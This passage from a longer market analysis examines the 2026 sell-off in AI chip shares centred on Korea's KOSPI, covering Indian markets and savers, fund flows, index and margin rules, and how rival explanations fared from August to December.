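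One month can't establish a correlation, but the effect of the country weights can be calculated whether or not July was typical. At the start of the year, Korea was about 13% of the index and Taiwan about 21%, judging by how much each has risen since. If those weights had still applied at the end of June, the same country returns would have left the index almost exactly flat in July. The countries' returns could still offset one another, but the rally had changed how much of each country the saver owned.

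A saver could have avoided most of the July losses by choosing a fund on FTSE's emerging index, but would have gained less over the year so far. In euros, a fund on FTSE's index had gained 13.46% for the year by 13 September, and one on MSCI's had gained 25.96%, according to justETF's *Market Overview* (2026).

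## India's stock market and Indian savers

India has no large maker of AI chips, and its stock market hardly moved while Korea's collapsed. The Nifty 50, an index of 50 large Indian companies, rose by about 1% between 1 and 29 July. Foreigners bought Indian shares on balance that month, after selling them heavily for most of the year. But Indians who had put savings into foreign chip shares lost money.

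### Why foreign investors had left

India's stock market was worth a record $5.73 trillion in September 2024. By May 2026 it had lost $924 billion of that, according to ThePrint's *India missed out on AI* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. Taiwan's market overtook it in late May and Korea's did so within seven days, according to Anand Rathi's *Why Taiwan and South Korea's Stock Markets Surged Past India in 2026* (2026).

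Korea's lead over India didn't last. After the July falls, Korea's market was worth $3.9 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). Companies listed on the Bombay exchange were worth about 474 trillion rupees, or $5 trillion, on 23 June, and Indian share prices changed little over the following weeks.

India's weight in the MSCI Emerging Markets Index fell from 19% to about 12% in a year. Part of the fall was automatic, because other markets rose faster. If Indian shares lose 5% while the whole index gains 50%, a 19% weight drops to about 12% even if nobody sells Indian shares.

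However, foreigners sold $29 billion of Indian shares in the first half of 2026, according to *Is India Asia's ultimate 'anti-AI' trade?* (Raychaudhuri, 2026). Goldman Sachs calculated that by May their share of the market was at its lowest in 14 years. The fund manager M&G blamed AI for about two-thirds of the money moved out of India, since investors wanted chipmakers and India had none to offer. Indian shares were also expensive, and profit growth had slowed.

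The timing suggests that oil mattered too. *Has the AI Bubble Burst?* (Krishna, 2026) reports that about $27 billion left in the four months before July. Nearly all of the half-year's selling therefore came after the war with Iran began on 28 February. India imports most of its oil, so higher oil prices weaken the rupee and raise inflation. But the chip rally was also at its strongest in those months, so the timing doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

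In the first half of the year, Indian institutions bought a net 4.3 trillion rupees of shares, more than the roughly 2.7 trillion that foreigners sold, according to NISM's *How The KOSPI Index Fell off a Cliff* (2026). NISM, the National Institute of Securities Markets, is a training institute that India's market regulator founded. Much of the institutions' money came from systematic investment plans, through which households pay a fixed sum into a mutual fund every month.

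Korean households also bought what foreigners sold, on a very large scale, until their purchases shrank in July, although NISM treats Indian savers as a cushion that Korea lacked. The two groups differed more in how they bought. An Indian saver's monthly payment out of salary continues unless the saver cancels it, and a broker can't force the sale of the investments it buys. Many Koreans had borrowed to invest, or bought because prices had just fallen.

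### The argument that India gains when AI shares fall

An emerging-markets fund that sells Samsung usually has to put the money into another emerging market. India was an obvious candidate in July because most funds owned so little of it. Barclays had found in June that India was the largest underweight in emerging-market portfolios (Outlook Business, 2026). HSBC raised its view of India to neutral around the end of July, and its Asia strategist, Herald van der Linde, said the swings in AI shares were making investors diversify.

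Foreigners bought a net $2.12 billion of Indian shares in July, according to LSEG data reported by Dogra. That was more than they bought in any of the other six Asian markets counted, but only about 7% of what they had sold in India in the first half of the year. They sold 429 billion rupees (about $4.5 billion) of shares in the first six days of June alone, according to The Free Press Journal (2026).

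The buying was also uneven. *The Nifty claws back to 23,767* (Pant, 2026) reports that foreigners sold a net 72 billion rupees of Indian shares over five sessions in late July. Oil was expensive that week, and the United States imposed a 10% tariff on most Indian exports. Foreigners sold even though chip shares were weak too, so the supposed switch into India could easily stop when India had bad news of its own.

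Another version of the argument concerns India's IT services companies, led by Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, which build and maintain computer systems for foreign clients. Generative AI can automate much of the coding, testing and office work they charge for. Investors who expect that to happen over the next ten years will pay less for the shares today, even if this year's profit is unchanged. The Nifty IT index, which tracks these companies, had lost more than 26% by mid-May.

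The Nifty IT index gained 16.77% in July, according to Business Today's *Nifty IT stocks rebound in July as semiconductor shares falter* (2026). The managing director of Equirus Wealth linked the recovery to the fading of the AI rally in Korea and Taiwan. IT companies made up about 8% of the Nifty 50, so this would have added about 1.3 percentage points to the index. The whole Nifty 50 rose by about 1%, so its other shares were roughly flat overall. India's apparent gain from the sell-off was mostly a rebound in IT shares, which had fallen sharply earlier.

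Elsewhere too, companies that use AI in their products gained while makers of AI hardware fell in the five weeks to 28 July, according to MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026). Some traders had probably bet on chipmakers and against software firms, and buying back the software shares to close those bets would lift Infosys whether or not its prospects had improved.

This trading explanation is more convincing than the idea that investors had stopped believing in AI. Most of July's bad news was about data-centre costs, chip supply and competition from China, and none of it made AI less able to write code. The cheap Chinese model Kimi K3 should even have worried Infosys shareholders, because it lowers the price of automating the work that Infosys sells.

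### Days when Indian shares fell too

If Indian shares reliably gained from doubts about AI, they should have risen whenever Korean chip shares crashed. Their record is mixed.

| Date | KOSPI | Nifty 50 | Indian software and AI-themed shares | Other news for India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | −9.99% | −1.16% | Nifty IT down more than 2% | Weaker forecast from Accenture; fear of higher US interest rates |
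| 2 July | −7.89% | +0.71% | Software shares rebounded after four losing sessions | Oil at $70–71 a barrel; stronger rupee |
| 7 July | −4.9% | – | Netweb, Black Box and E2E Networks down as much as 10% | – |
| 29 July | −5.98% | +1.10% | Nifty IT up 2.32% | Oil up more than 6% |

On 23 June, Outlook Business called technology the hardest-hit sector of the Indian market, with Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro and HCL Technologies down by as much as 3.5%. Vinod Nair of Geojit Investments, an analyst it quoted, thought metals fell furthest. Software accounted for only about a sixth of the Nifty's loss, because software stocks make up 8% of the index and fell just over 2%, which took less than 0.2 percentage points off it.

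The software shares had a separate reason to fall. Accenture, an international consulting firm that competes with Indian software companies for large contracts, had cut the top of its revenue forecast the week before, which suggested that clients were postponing projects. Bank of America had also begun to predict three American interest-rate rises in 2026, which was a concern for the whole Indian market because higher American rates tend to draw money away from emerging markets.

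The rise on 2 July is weak evidence for the anti-AI argument because cheap oil and progress in talks between the United States and Iran were helping India that day (India Infoline, 2026). The session of 29 July is a better test because oil rose sharply, which should have hurt Indian shares. The Nifty still gained, and foreigners bought a net 30 billion rupees of shares, according to the newsletter DayStarter (2026).

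Shares in small Indian companies that depend on AI spending moved much more like SK Hynix's. Netweb builds powerful servers, E2E Networks rents out AI processors and Black Box installs equipment in data centres. Moneycontrol's *AI Stocks* (2026) attributes their falls on 7 July to the global technology sell-off, high share prices and worries about AI companies' earnings. All three fell heavily again on 15 September, as did Anant Raj, a property developer that has moved into data centres (Moneycontrol's *AI Stock Crash* (2026)).

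These companies are tiny compared with Infosys, so they had little effect on the Nifty. But India's exposure to AI spending is growing. Raychaudhuri counts $57 billion of planned infrastructure spending over five years by Google, Microsoft and Amazon, $100 billion by the Indian conglomerate Adani and $30 billion by the investment firm Blackstone. Raychaudhuri prefers to call India a bet against "AI concentration", because its market includes some AI business but doesn't depend on a few chipmakers.

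That description fits July well, when investors mostly moved money between markets. If a much worse AI crash made them sell everything to raise cash, India's lack of chipmakers would protect it much less. Deccan Chronicle warns that such a crash could lead foreigners to pull money out of India, weaken the rupee and slow hiring at the Indian offices of multinational companies.

Nithin Kamath, founder of the large Indian broker Zerodha, claimed more modestly in November that having no AI companies had made Indian shares less volatile (Business Today's *India bucks Asian market sell off as 'anti AI trade' gains traction* (2026)). The June and July sessions support this. The Nifty fell about 1% on a day when the KOSPI lost 10%.

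### Money entering Korea and leaving India

Figures from the Indian broker Elara Securities seem to contradict the July data. Business Today's *India vs Taiwan, South Korea* (8 August 2026) reported Elara's finding that $3.5 billion had flowed into Korea and $1.8 billion into Taiwan, while savers were still withdrawing money from India-focused funds.

The two sets of figures cover different periods. Taiwan's inflow was the largest in 23 weeks, so Elara's numbers appear to be weekly ones from around the start of August. The KOSPI had its record rebound on 31 July, when foreigners bought about $5 billion of Korean shares. Money could easily have flowed into Korea in a week that included or followed that session, after flowing out over the previous month.

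The two sources also cover different transactions. The LSEG data cover all foreigners' purchases and sales of shares in each market, while Elara's tracker covers clients' money going into and out of funds. If a general emerging-markets fund sells $300 million of Samsung shares and buys $300 million of Indian bank shares, the purchase adds to India's inflow in the LSEG data but doesn't affect Elara's tracker, because the fund's clients haven't added or withdrawn any money.

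Suppose that in the same week clients withdraw $100 million from funds that invest only in India, and those funds sell Indian shares to repay them. It would then be correct to report both that foreigners as a whole bought a net $200 million of Indian shares and that India-focused funds had $100 million in withdrawals.

Elara's other figures support this explanation. General emerging-markets funds received $4 billion, their largest inflow in six months. If they invested it in proportion to the MSCI index, close to $500 million went to India without being counted in flows to India-focused funds.

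Those specialised funds also account for a limited part of the earlier selling. The largest withdrawals came from funds based in Luxembourg ($3.5 billion), the United States ($2.4 billion) and Japan ($2.1 billion), according to Open Magazine's *AI investment boom triggers massive outflows from India-focused equity funds* (2026). These withdrawals total $8 billion, while all foreigners sold $29 billion in the first half. The periods may not match exactly, but other investors must have done most of the selling.

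Professional managers had begun to buy Indian shares while ordinary savers abroad were still pulling their money out. Savers often follow past returns, and India's had been poor. But since mid-June, India-focused funds had beaten general emerging-markets funds by about 10%, Elara found, and withdrawals were slowing.

### How Indians buy foreign chip shares

The simplest way for an Indian saver to own foreign chip shares is through an Indian mutual fund, which they can buy in rupees without a foreign account. In November, Moneycontrol (2026) listed 13 Indian funds and ETFs that held Nvidia, several of which track American indexes such as the Nasdaq 100.

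The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), caps how much these funds can invest abroad. In 2021 it set the cap at $7 billion for the whole industry's foreign securities, with another $1 billion for foreign ETFs. The industry came close to the cap early in 2022 and had to stop investing new money abroad, and many funds have since closed to new investors for long periods.

The cap protects India's currency reserves more than it protects savers. It limits the total sent abroad but doesn't limit how much of their wealth savers keep in units they already own. It can also add a risk, because an Indian ETF that can't buy more foreign shares can't issue more units, and buyers may bid the existing units above the value of the fund's assets. Someone who pays a 15% premium loses 13% if the premium disappears, even if the fund's shares hold their price. The limit on SK Hynix's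 ADRs similarly kept their price above the Seoul price.

Savers can avoid the cap by sending money abroad themselves. Under the Liberalised Remittance Scheme, India's central bank has for years let each resident send out up to $250,000 per financial year. That was about 23.7 million rupees at June's exchange rate, far more than most people could use. Indians sent about $1.5 billion abroad under the scheme to buy shares and bonds in the year to March 2024, according to the central bank's data.

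Neither sum is large for a country whose own shares are worth about $5 trillion. A 20% loss on $8 billion of foreign holdings would be $1.6 billion, or 0.03% of the Indian market's value. The funds' loss could be larger, because rising prices may have taken their foreign holdings well beyond the $8 billion cap. The July sell-off seriously affected some Indian households but had very little effect on Indian savings as a whole.

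*AI Stock Crash* (Singh and Jerome, 2026) describes one of those households. Rohan Mehta (not his real name) is a 38-year-old product head at a software firm in Bengaluru who earns about 5 million rupees a year. He began cautiously in early 2025 with an S&P 500 index fund. As AI shares rose, he used the remittance scheme to buy AI and chip shares and ETFs, and high returns then drew him to Taiwan and Korea. By November, after another fall in AI shares, he was wondering whether to sell.

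His job makes the risk harder to judge. If AI replaces programmers, his employer may suffer while his chip shares do well, so the shares partly insure him against that outcome. If companies stop spending on technology altogether, he could lose money on his shares just as his job becomes less secure.

Indians with an American brokerage account can invest in Korea through funds listed in New York. *KOSPI's Wild Summer* (Bihani, 2026), published on the website of the Indian investment app INDmoney, compares the main ones. The iShares MSCI South Korea ETF charges 0.59% a year, holds about 83 companies and has about 47% of its money in Samsung and SK Hynix. The Franklin FTSE South Korea ETF charges 0.09% a year and holds about 150 companies.

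The fee difference is 500 rupees a year on a holding of 100,000 rupees, which adds up over decades but mattered very little in July. Bihani published the comparison on 13 July, when the KOSPI had fallen 27% from its intraday peak, and called the market cheap by past standards. The index lost another 18% between that day's close and 30 July, then recovered most of that loss in the next session. INDmoney earns money when Indians invest abroad, so it has an interest in presenting a crash as an opportunity, although Bihani warns that prices could fall further.

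### One portfolio in rupees

Suppose an Indian saver had 1 million rupees abroad at the end of June, spread across holdings like Mehta's. The proportions are invented. The table uses July's index returns in dollars, with the rupee's exchange rate held constant. A fund of shares in developed countries stands in for Mehta's American index fund.

| Holding | Value on 30 June (rupees) | Return in July | Gain or loss (rupees) |
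|---|---|---|---|
| Developed-country shares | 400,000 | +0.5% | +2,000 |
| Chip shares worldwide | 300,000 | −13.2% | −39,600 |
| Korean shares | 150,000 | −17.1% | −25,700 |
| Taiwanese shares | 150,000 | −5.8% | −8,700 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | −7.2% | −72,000 |

The loss equals about five days of Mehta's pay. More than half of it comes from the general chip fund, which many savers would consider safer than a Korean fund. The Korean holding is half the size of the chip fund holding but loses almost two-thirds as much.

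A weaker rupee would have reduced the loss, because each dollar of foreign shares would have been worth more rupees. A 1% fall in the rupee would have cut the loss by about 9,300 rupees, to about 62,700. The rupee did weaken after fighting resumed in the Middle East in early July, so the actual loss was probably somewhat smaller than the table shows.

People who bought at the top did worse. The main American chip ETF lost 20% between 22 June and mid-July, according to Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026). A saver who put 300,000 rupees into it on 22 June would have been down about 60,000 by mid-July.

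The funds in such a portfolio also overlap because S&P 500, Nasdaq and chip funds all own Nvidia, so a saver with all three may be making nearly the same bet three times. Business Standard's *AI, semiconductor stocks fall* (2026) reports experts' advice to check for shared holdings. Singh and Jerome recommend bringing foreign investments back to their originally planned proportion, for example 20% of all stock holdings.

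Rebalancing to a fixed share of foreign stocks would have helped before July. Suppose a saver starts with 200,000 rupees abroad and 800,000 at home. The foreign part doubles while the Indian part loses 5%, so foreign shares become 34% of the total. To return to 20%, the saver sells 168,000 rupees of foreign shares. A 7.2% fall in the rest then costs about 16,700 rupees instead of 28,800. The saver would gain less, however, if the rally continued.

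### Would India's index rules have helped Korea?

NISM argues that India's regulations make a Korean-style crash much less likely. Since 2019, SEBI has required any index that an ETF or index fund follows to contain at least ten shares. No share can exceed 25% of the index, or 35% if the index covers a single industry or theme, and the three largest together can't exceed 65%.

Under these limits, two companies could each make up 25% of an index and a third 15%, so NISM is wrong to say that the rule "directly forbids" two shares from making up 40 to 50%.

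The KOSPI would have only narrowly broken the rule at the end of June, and capping both companies at 25% would have reduced its July loss by less than one percentage point. The rule also applies only to indexes that funds track, so it couldn't have reduced the two companies' importance to the Korean economy.

Korea had a similar rule for its own ETFs until regulators relaxed it in April 2026. Such a rule protects savers only as long as the authorities resist pressure to relax it during a boom, and India's rule hasn't been through a boom like Korea's.

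The Nifty is diversified because India's largest companies are in different industries. Financial companies make up about 36% of the index, oil and gas 9.6%, IT 8.4% and carmakers 7.1%. Even so, banks can fall together in a credit crisis. A 15% drop in the share prices of its financial companies would take 5.4 percentage points off the Nifty, compared with the 7.0 percentage points that Samsung and SK Hynix took off the KOSPI on 28 July.

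NISM also mentions India's circuit breakers, which stop trading when an index has moved by 10%, 15% or 20%. The first threshold is higher than Korea's 8%, and in Korea it would have halted trading on July 28 and 29, but probably not on July 7 or 13. India had no market-wide halts that summer because its indexes never came close to moving 10%, so the period doesn't show how well its circuit breakers work.

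### Borrowed money in India

India doesn't permit leveraged single-stock ETFs, and this rule would have made the clearest difference in Korea. Without these funds, the worst days in Seoul would probably have been milder, though in Zhao's model the funds account for little of July's total loss. Shenoy, the head of the Indian fund manager Capitalmind, called such funds "pure gambling" in Business Today (2026), although he was talking about funds that aim for triple leverage, and Korea's aim for double.

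India does allow margin loans, which it calls the margin trading facility (MTF). Kamath said in late July that this lending was by far the biggest risk Zerodha had taken since it started in 2010, and that Korea's crash was his "biggest nightmare as a broker" (*The risks behind growing MTF book*, on Zerodha's forum). Outlook Money reported that Indian margin loans grew 60% in the year to May, although share prices mostly moved sideways.

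*India's ₹1.43 Trillion Margin Boom Carries a Korean Warning* (Krishnadevan, 2026) reports that Indian margin loans reached a record 1.44 trillion rupees on 28 July, the day the KOSPI fell by almost 11%, and were 1.43 trillion two days later. The sell-off evidently didn't deter Indian borrowers, as the total had risen to about 1.5 trillion rupees, or nearly $16 billion, by 25 August, according to Outlook Money.

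India's margin loans in July equaled about 0.3% of the value of all Indian shares, compared with about 0.5% in Korea. A contributor to the Zerodha forum puts India's figure at 0.62%, perhaps because that calculation leaves out shares that founders and the government never sell.

The average does not show how easily brokers could sell the shares that secure the loans. Koreans had borrowed heavily to buy Samsung and SK Hynix, which trade in such large volumes that a broker could nearly always sell them at some price. Indian brokers typically lend against about 1,500 shares. Kamath said that at least half of Zerodha's 90 billion rupees of loans were secured on shares without futures or options, which can fall to their daily price limit day after day.

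A daily limit stops a share from trading below a set price, but it can also prevent a lender from selling the shares in time to recover a loan. Suppose an investor buys 100,000 rupees of a small company's shares with 25,000 rupees of savings and a 75,000-rupee loan from a broker. The shares then fall by a 5% limit every day, with no buyers. After five days they are worth about 77,400 rupees. After six they are worth about 73,500, less than the loan, and the broker hasn't been able to sell any.

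NISM's other safeguard is that Indian brokers must collect part of the price before a trade. Korean brokers did this too, but it didn't prevent forced sales. Indian exchanges can also demand full payment in advance for shares with suspicious or very volatile trading. The same rule in Korea would have kept a lot of borrowed money out of SK Hynix shares in the spring of 2026, but it is hard to imagine officials imposing it on one of Korea's two largest companies during a rally that the government was proud of.

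India's rules would therefore have prevented some of Korea's most violent swings, but most of July's loss would have remained. India's own weak point is the shares of small and medium-sized companies, which many investors have bought with borrowed money and few people buy in a panic. A crash in those shares could ruin many borrowers even if the Nifty, which contains only the 50 largest companies, fell much less.

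## Rival explanations, tested against the following months

Analysts disagreed about whether the July sell-off was the end of a bubble in AI shares, a burst of selling by investors who had borrowed too much, or the result of a weakness in the Korean market. The KOSPI lost about another quarter of its value between early October and 20 November, while Korean chip exports kept growing. This second fall is a better test of the explanations than July, because analysts had proposed them before it happened.

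### What the analysts expected

Capital Economics, a research firm in London, made the most specific forecast. On 25 June, three days after the KOSPI's record close, it described AI shares as an "equity bubble close to bursting", according to Ma's *AI boom may be on its last legs* (2026). The firm expected the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to end 2026 at 8,250, 12% above its late-June level, and then fall 21% to 6,500 by the end of 2027.

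The firm treated the KOSPI's swings as a warning. James Reilly, one of its economists, noted that falls like that of 23 June had previously happened only in bear markets, or long declines, such as those during the Asian financial crisis and the dot-com crash. Ma attributes that day's fall to SK Hynix's comments about plans to slow its AI memory business, although Goldman and Towfighi had found no obvious catalyst. Reilly thought the worldwide reaction to one Korean company's news showed how much share prices had come to depend on chipmakers.

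Capital Economics accepted that AI companies' profits were real, unlike those of many internet start-ups around 2000, but argued that investors' forecasts of future profits were becoming unrealistic. If so, a company's shares could fall despite record results, because investors had already priced in even better ones.

Ludovic Subran, chief investment officer of the insurer Allianz, saw the amount of money companies were raising as a sign of a bubble. In June alone, SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its stock-market listing and $25 billion in bonds a few days later, and Alphabet sold nearly $85 billion of new shares.

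The question of whether an AI bubble was forming was still fairly new to the general public. CNA's explainer on it, *Why AI stocks are whipsawing markets from Wall Street to Seoul* (2026), appeared on 2 July, two hours before the Seoul market opened and fell 7.89%.

Lale Akoner of the trading platform eToro blamed a crowded trade and debt, and thought the AI business was intact. A trade is crowded when so many investors own the same shares that few are left to buy when some want to sell. In June, JPMorgan had similarly warned of a high probability of a "flash-crash" in the most popular shares, but still raised its forecast for the S&P 500. If Akoner was right, prices should have recovered once the investors who had borrowed had sold, because nothing had happened to the companies' profits.

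Daniel Morris, chief market strategist at BNP Paribas Asset Management, also called the sell-off more technical than fundamental. In *View from the markets*, Morris (2026) found little contagion beyond technology hardware. Hardware and chip shares had dropped 15.6% from their peak in emerging markets and 5.8% in the United States, while shares outside technology had risen slightly. But his data end on 24 July, before the KOSPI lost 17% in the three sessions from 28 to 30 July, so the note describes a much milder stage of the sell-off.

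The Australian bank Macquarie expected a series of smaller bubbles rather than one large one, so a collapse in memory shares would be followed by a boom in another group of AI shares. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, worried about the returns on AI spending. If data centres earn too little, their owners should suffer along with the companies that supply them.

In *South Korea's stock market crash*, published in The New Indian Express, Basu (2026) argues that AI was only the trigger and that the deeper causes were mostly Korean: the weight of two companies in the market, the power of family-run business groups and the amount of borrowed money. If so, Korean shares should fall much further than similar shares elsewhere whenever investors become nervous.

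Basu's timeline is a weak point. Basu says selling in chip shares set off margin calls on 28 July, but the KOSPI had already lost 20% that month by the evening of the 27th. Basu also wrongly calls the 28 July fall the index's largest ever one-day drop.

### From August to early December

The table follows the KOSPI from its first session after July to 4 December.

| Date (2026) | Close | Change on the day | Reported reason |
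|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 6,257.45 | −5.12% | Profit-taking after the record gain of 31 July |
| 13 August | 6,813.34 | +3.56% | Rally in chip shares |
| 31 August | 6,820.02 | +0.46% | Samsung and SK Hynix buying back their own shares |
| 3 September | 6,579.48 | +0.26% | Purchases by companies |
| 5 November | 5,383.80 | −5.28% | Democratic victory in the American midterm elections |
| 6 November | 5,059.69 | −6.02% | Fear of limits on American data centres |
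| 17 November | 4,968.48 | −2.59% | Nvidia's leadership; new American export controls |
| 20 November | 4,869.96 | −5.21% | Doubts about returns on AI investment |
| 25 November | 4,697.51 | −6.16% | Fall in American technology shares |
| 1 December | 5,284.58 | +1.21% | Record Korean exports |
| 3 December | 5,518.27 | +3.17% | Foreign and institutional buying |
| 4 December | 5,241.55 | −5.01% | Report of weak revenue at OpenAI |

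August looked like a recovery. Chip shares led the KOSPI to four straight gains up to 13 August, according to Lee Yeon-woo's *Chip rally lifts KOSPI 3.56% in 4th straight gain* (2026). Subhani's *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (2026) reported on 11 August that most analysts thought July was not the end of the data-centre boom. The KOSPI finished August 3.4% higher but still 25% below its June record.

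The buying behind this recovery was thin. Foreign investors were net buyers in August for the first time in 2026, but only by a modest amount (Choi, *Foreigners turn net buyers for 1st month this year*, 2026). On 31 August, households, foreigners and institutions were all net sellers, while companies bought a net 1.57 trillion won (Lee Yeon-woo, *KOSPI reverses losses as Samsung, SK hynix buybacks lift sentiment*, 2026). The pattern was the same on 3 September, when companies bought almost 1.6 trillion won (Lee Hyo-jin, *KOSPI ends slightly higher after intraday swings*, 2026). Share buybacks raise demand only while they last, and these two sessions suggest that few other investors wanted to buy at those prices.

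Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities calculated on 20 November that the KOSPI had fallen 26% since early October, according to Lee Yeon-woo's *Seoul stocks dip to 10-month low* (2026). That implies the index was at about 6,580 when this second fall began in early October, almost exactly where it had ended July.

That fall started with the hyperscalers. Their shares dropped in October, and the selling spread to the chipmakers and cloud companies that supply them, as Khanna described at the end of the month in *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026). The KOSPI apparently had a trading halt in mid-October, since Prokerala's *AI rout prompts KOSPI to tumble below 5,000 after US midterm elections* (2026) describes the halt of 6 November as the first in 16 sessions. About half of the decline between early October and 20 November came by the close on 4 November, before the two large falls that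 followed the American elections.

Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and investors feared they would slow data-centre construction. The KOSPI lost 5.28% on 5 November, but Han thought projects already under way were unlikely to face major delays, according to Park's *KOSPI tumbles as Democrat sweep fuels AI infrastructure concerns* (2026). Overnight, Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called for a pause in data-centre projects until there were safeguards for residents, and the Nasdaq fell more than 5%. The Seoul market was down over 8% three minutes after it opened on 6 November, which triggered a circuit breaker, and it closed 6.02% lower, as Park and Jun reported in *Black Friday* (2026).

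The index first closed below 5,000 on 17 November. Investors were worried about who would run Nvidia and about new American controls on remote access to advanced chips, according to Lee Hyo-jin's *KOSPI tumbles below 5,000 for 1st time in 9 months* (2026). The close on 20 November was the lowest in ten months, and the index then fell further. The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares retreat over 6% on revived AI uncertainties* (2026) gives a close of 4,697.51 for 25 November, 48% below the June record.

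The KOSPI then rose for six sessions, gaining 17.5%. Lee Hyo-jin's *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment* (2026) reported that investors also hoped the authorities would use an expanded fund to support the stock market. By the evening of 3 December, foreigners had been net buyers for five straight sessions, according to Lee Yeon-woo's *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500* (2026).

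On Friday 4 December it fell 5.01% to close at 5,241.55. That was 21% below its level at the end of July and 42% below the June record, but still 24% above where it started the year.

### Shares fell while chip exports grew

A drop in orders would have been the simplest bad news for a memory maker, but there was little sign of one by early December. South Korea's exports reached a record $121.6 billion in November, 100.2% more than a year before, an increase Lee Hyo-jin attributes to a sharp jump in chip shipments. An export figure combines price and quantity, so a collapse in memory prices should have shown up in it, at least for chips not sold under long-term contracts.

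Chipmakers were also reporting record profits when CNA's *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?* (2026) was published on 19 October, and technology companies were still investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Samsung and SK Hynix shares jumped around 10% on 28 October after strong chip earnings, but the index was lower again a week later. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, according to Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026), but its shares still fell 23% in the week to 20 November. Some of that fall was specific to Nvidia, whose co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive earlier that month. The board reinstated him on 23 November.

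Chinese competition hadn't ended the shortage either, although it had frightened investors in July. Fortune (2026) reported late that month that the world was short of memory and that Intel could not meet demand. Without the most advanced lithography machines, CXMT would have to print advanced chips in more steps, which costs more. Most of its chips were going into Chinese computers and phones.

Akoner's claim that the AI business was intact therefore held up through the autumn, at least for the companies that sell the equipment. But her explanation does not easily account for later share prices. On 4 December, SK Hynix's shares were worth 53% less than at the end of June, and Samsung's 43% less. Investors had four months to buy the shares back, and should have done so if a sound business were enough.

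The shares were also not expensive by the usual measure. Morris calculated that at the June peak emerging-market hardware makers traded at 11.3 times the next year's expected profits, below their long-run average of 13.9. Chipmakers traded at 15.8 times, somewhat above their average of 13.6. Korean shares as a whole cost just over five times expected profits at the end of July. If analysts' forecasts had stayed the same, the fall in prices since then would have reduced that multiple to about four.

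Such low prices suggest that investors expected profits to fall, so they don't disprove the bubble explanation. The profits themselves may have been unrealistic, since they depend on hyperscalers spending more on data centres every year. Morris had named a drop in this spending as the main risk to the market and took comfort from Alphabet's plans to increase it, although Alphabet's shares fell on that news.

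### Could the customers keep paying?

In July, investors worried that hyperscalers would run short of cash. By November, according to Croucher, the European Central Bank had found that free cash flow at most American hyperscalers had turned negative in 2026, and that they were increasingly borrowing to fill the gap. The bank cited forecasts that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $5.5 trillion by 2030. Borrowing was also becoming more expensive. The American government was paying nearly 5% a year on ten-year bonds, and the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates.

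Croucher attributes the November fall to concern about how companies finance AI rather than about AI itself. The events of 20 November fit this explanation well. Anthropic had completed the largest stock-market listing in history the day before, which should have eased doubts about demand for AI shares. Korean and other Asian shares fell anyway, and Lee Yeon-woo reports that remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about possibly issuing bonds had revived concern about the company's financing.

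How different AI shares moved is better evidence of the cause than the news on any one day. Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo had expected chipmakers and hyperscalers to fall together if investors feared cuts to data-centre budgets. They did so in October, but not in July. Wood's worry about returns predicts such a joint fall, which suggests that the October fall had a different cause from much of the July one.

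Rising interest rates could have produced the same pattern, since they reduce the value of nearly all shares. Kwon Hyo-sung, an economist at Bloomberg, thought Korean stocks needed both stable interest rates and confidence in AI to recover. Park Hye-ran of Samsung Securities thought fears about AI profits were excessive and called the Middle East the biggest uncertainty. Oil and interest rates probably explain a good part of the general decline, but they can't explain why some shares fell much more than others. On 5 November, SK Hynix lost 9.46% and Samsung 7.57%, while the drugmaker Celltrion gained 7.5%, helped by hopes that Democrats would favour cheaper medicines.

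The session of 4 December also suggested that Korean investors were closely watching the companies at the end of the chain. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue was falling short of its internal target. The KOSPI had risen by as much as 2.98% that morning but ended the day down 5.01%, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026). OpenAI's revenue matters to SK Hynix even if OpenAI buys no chips from it directly, because cloud companies build data centres partly on the expectation that OpenAI will pay to use them. Seo Sang-young of Mirae Asset Securities also mentioned ordinary profit-taking after six days of gains, so the report may not explain the whole fall.

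### The missing last surge

Capital Economics was right that AI shares were close to a large fall, but it expected them to rise first. That rise did not happen in Seoul. The KOSPI's record close of 22 June came before the firm's note, and its August closes of about 6,820 were far below that record. An investor who kept Korean shares because of the forecast would have lost heavily.

The American forecast is harder to judge because Capital Economics had predicted the S&P 500's collapse for 2027, so that part of its forecast was still open on 4 December. CNA's *Why are stock markets falling so sharply* (2026) reports that American shares were in a correction by 23 November, meaning they had fallen at least 10% from their peak. The comparison with the dot-com crash was by then common enough for CNA to put it in the headline.

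Macquarie's idea of successive smaller bubbles matches August fairly well. While the large chipmakers paused, buyers moved to battery, power equipment and biotechnology stocks. The Kosdaq rose about five times as much as the KOSPI that month (Lee Jung-ah, *Leading Stocks Shift in August*, 2026). The rotation was already visible on 3 August, when the Kosdaq gained 2.44% while the KOSPI lost 5.12% (Lee Yeon-woo, *KOSPI slides 5% after record surge, while funds rotate to Kosdaq*, 2026).

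The idea that one small bubble was replacing another fits November badly. If it were right, at least one large group of AI shares should have been doing well. On 20 November, however, SK Hynix fell 5.92%, the power-equipment maker LS Electric 9.19% and the circuit-board maker ISU Petasys 16.14%. The Kosdaq lost 5.71%. Power-equipment shares rose 13 to 20% on 3 December, after the US House of Representatives passed a bill, but one day of gains is not enough to show a new boom.

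### Did debt cause the second fall?

A fall caused by debt should end once borrowers have finished selling. For two months this seemed to have happened. Margin loans shrank by more than a quarter between late June and 3 August, and the KOSPI then rose 9% by the end of August.

Investors had started borrowing again before the second fall began, so it isn't strong evidence against the debt explanation. By the end of August, new margin loans had replaced more than half of what borrowers had repaid since June. Many of the new loans must have been secured on shares bought when the KOSPI was between 6,200 and 6,900. An investor who borrowed at 6,600 would have faced a 20% loss at 5,280, a level the index fell through on 6 November. Forced sales could therefore have deepened the decline in November, but they can't have started it in October, when hyperscalers' shares were falling in New York.

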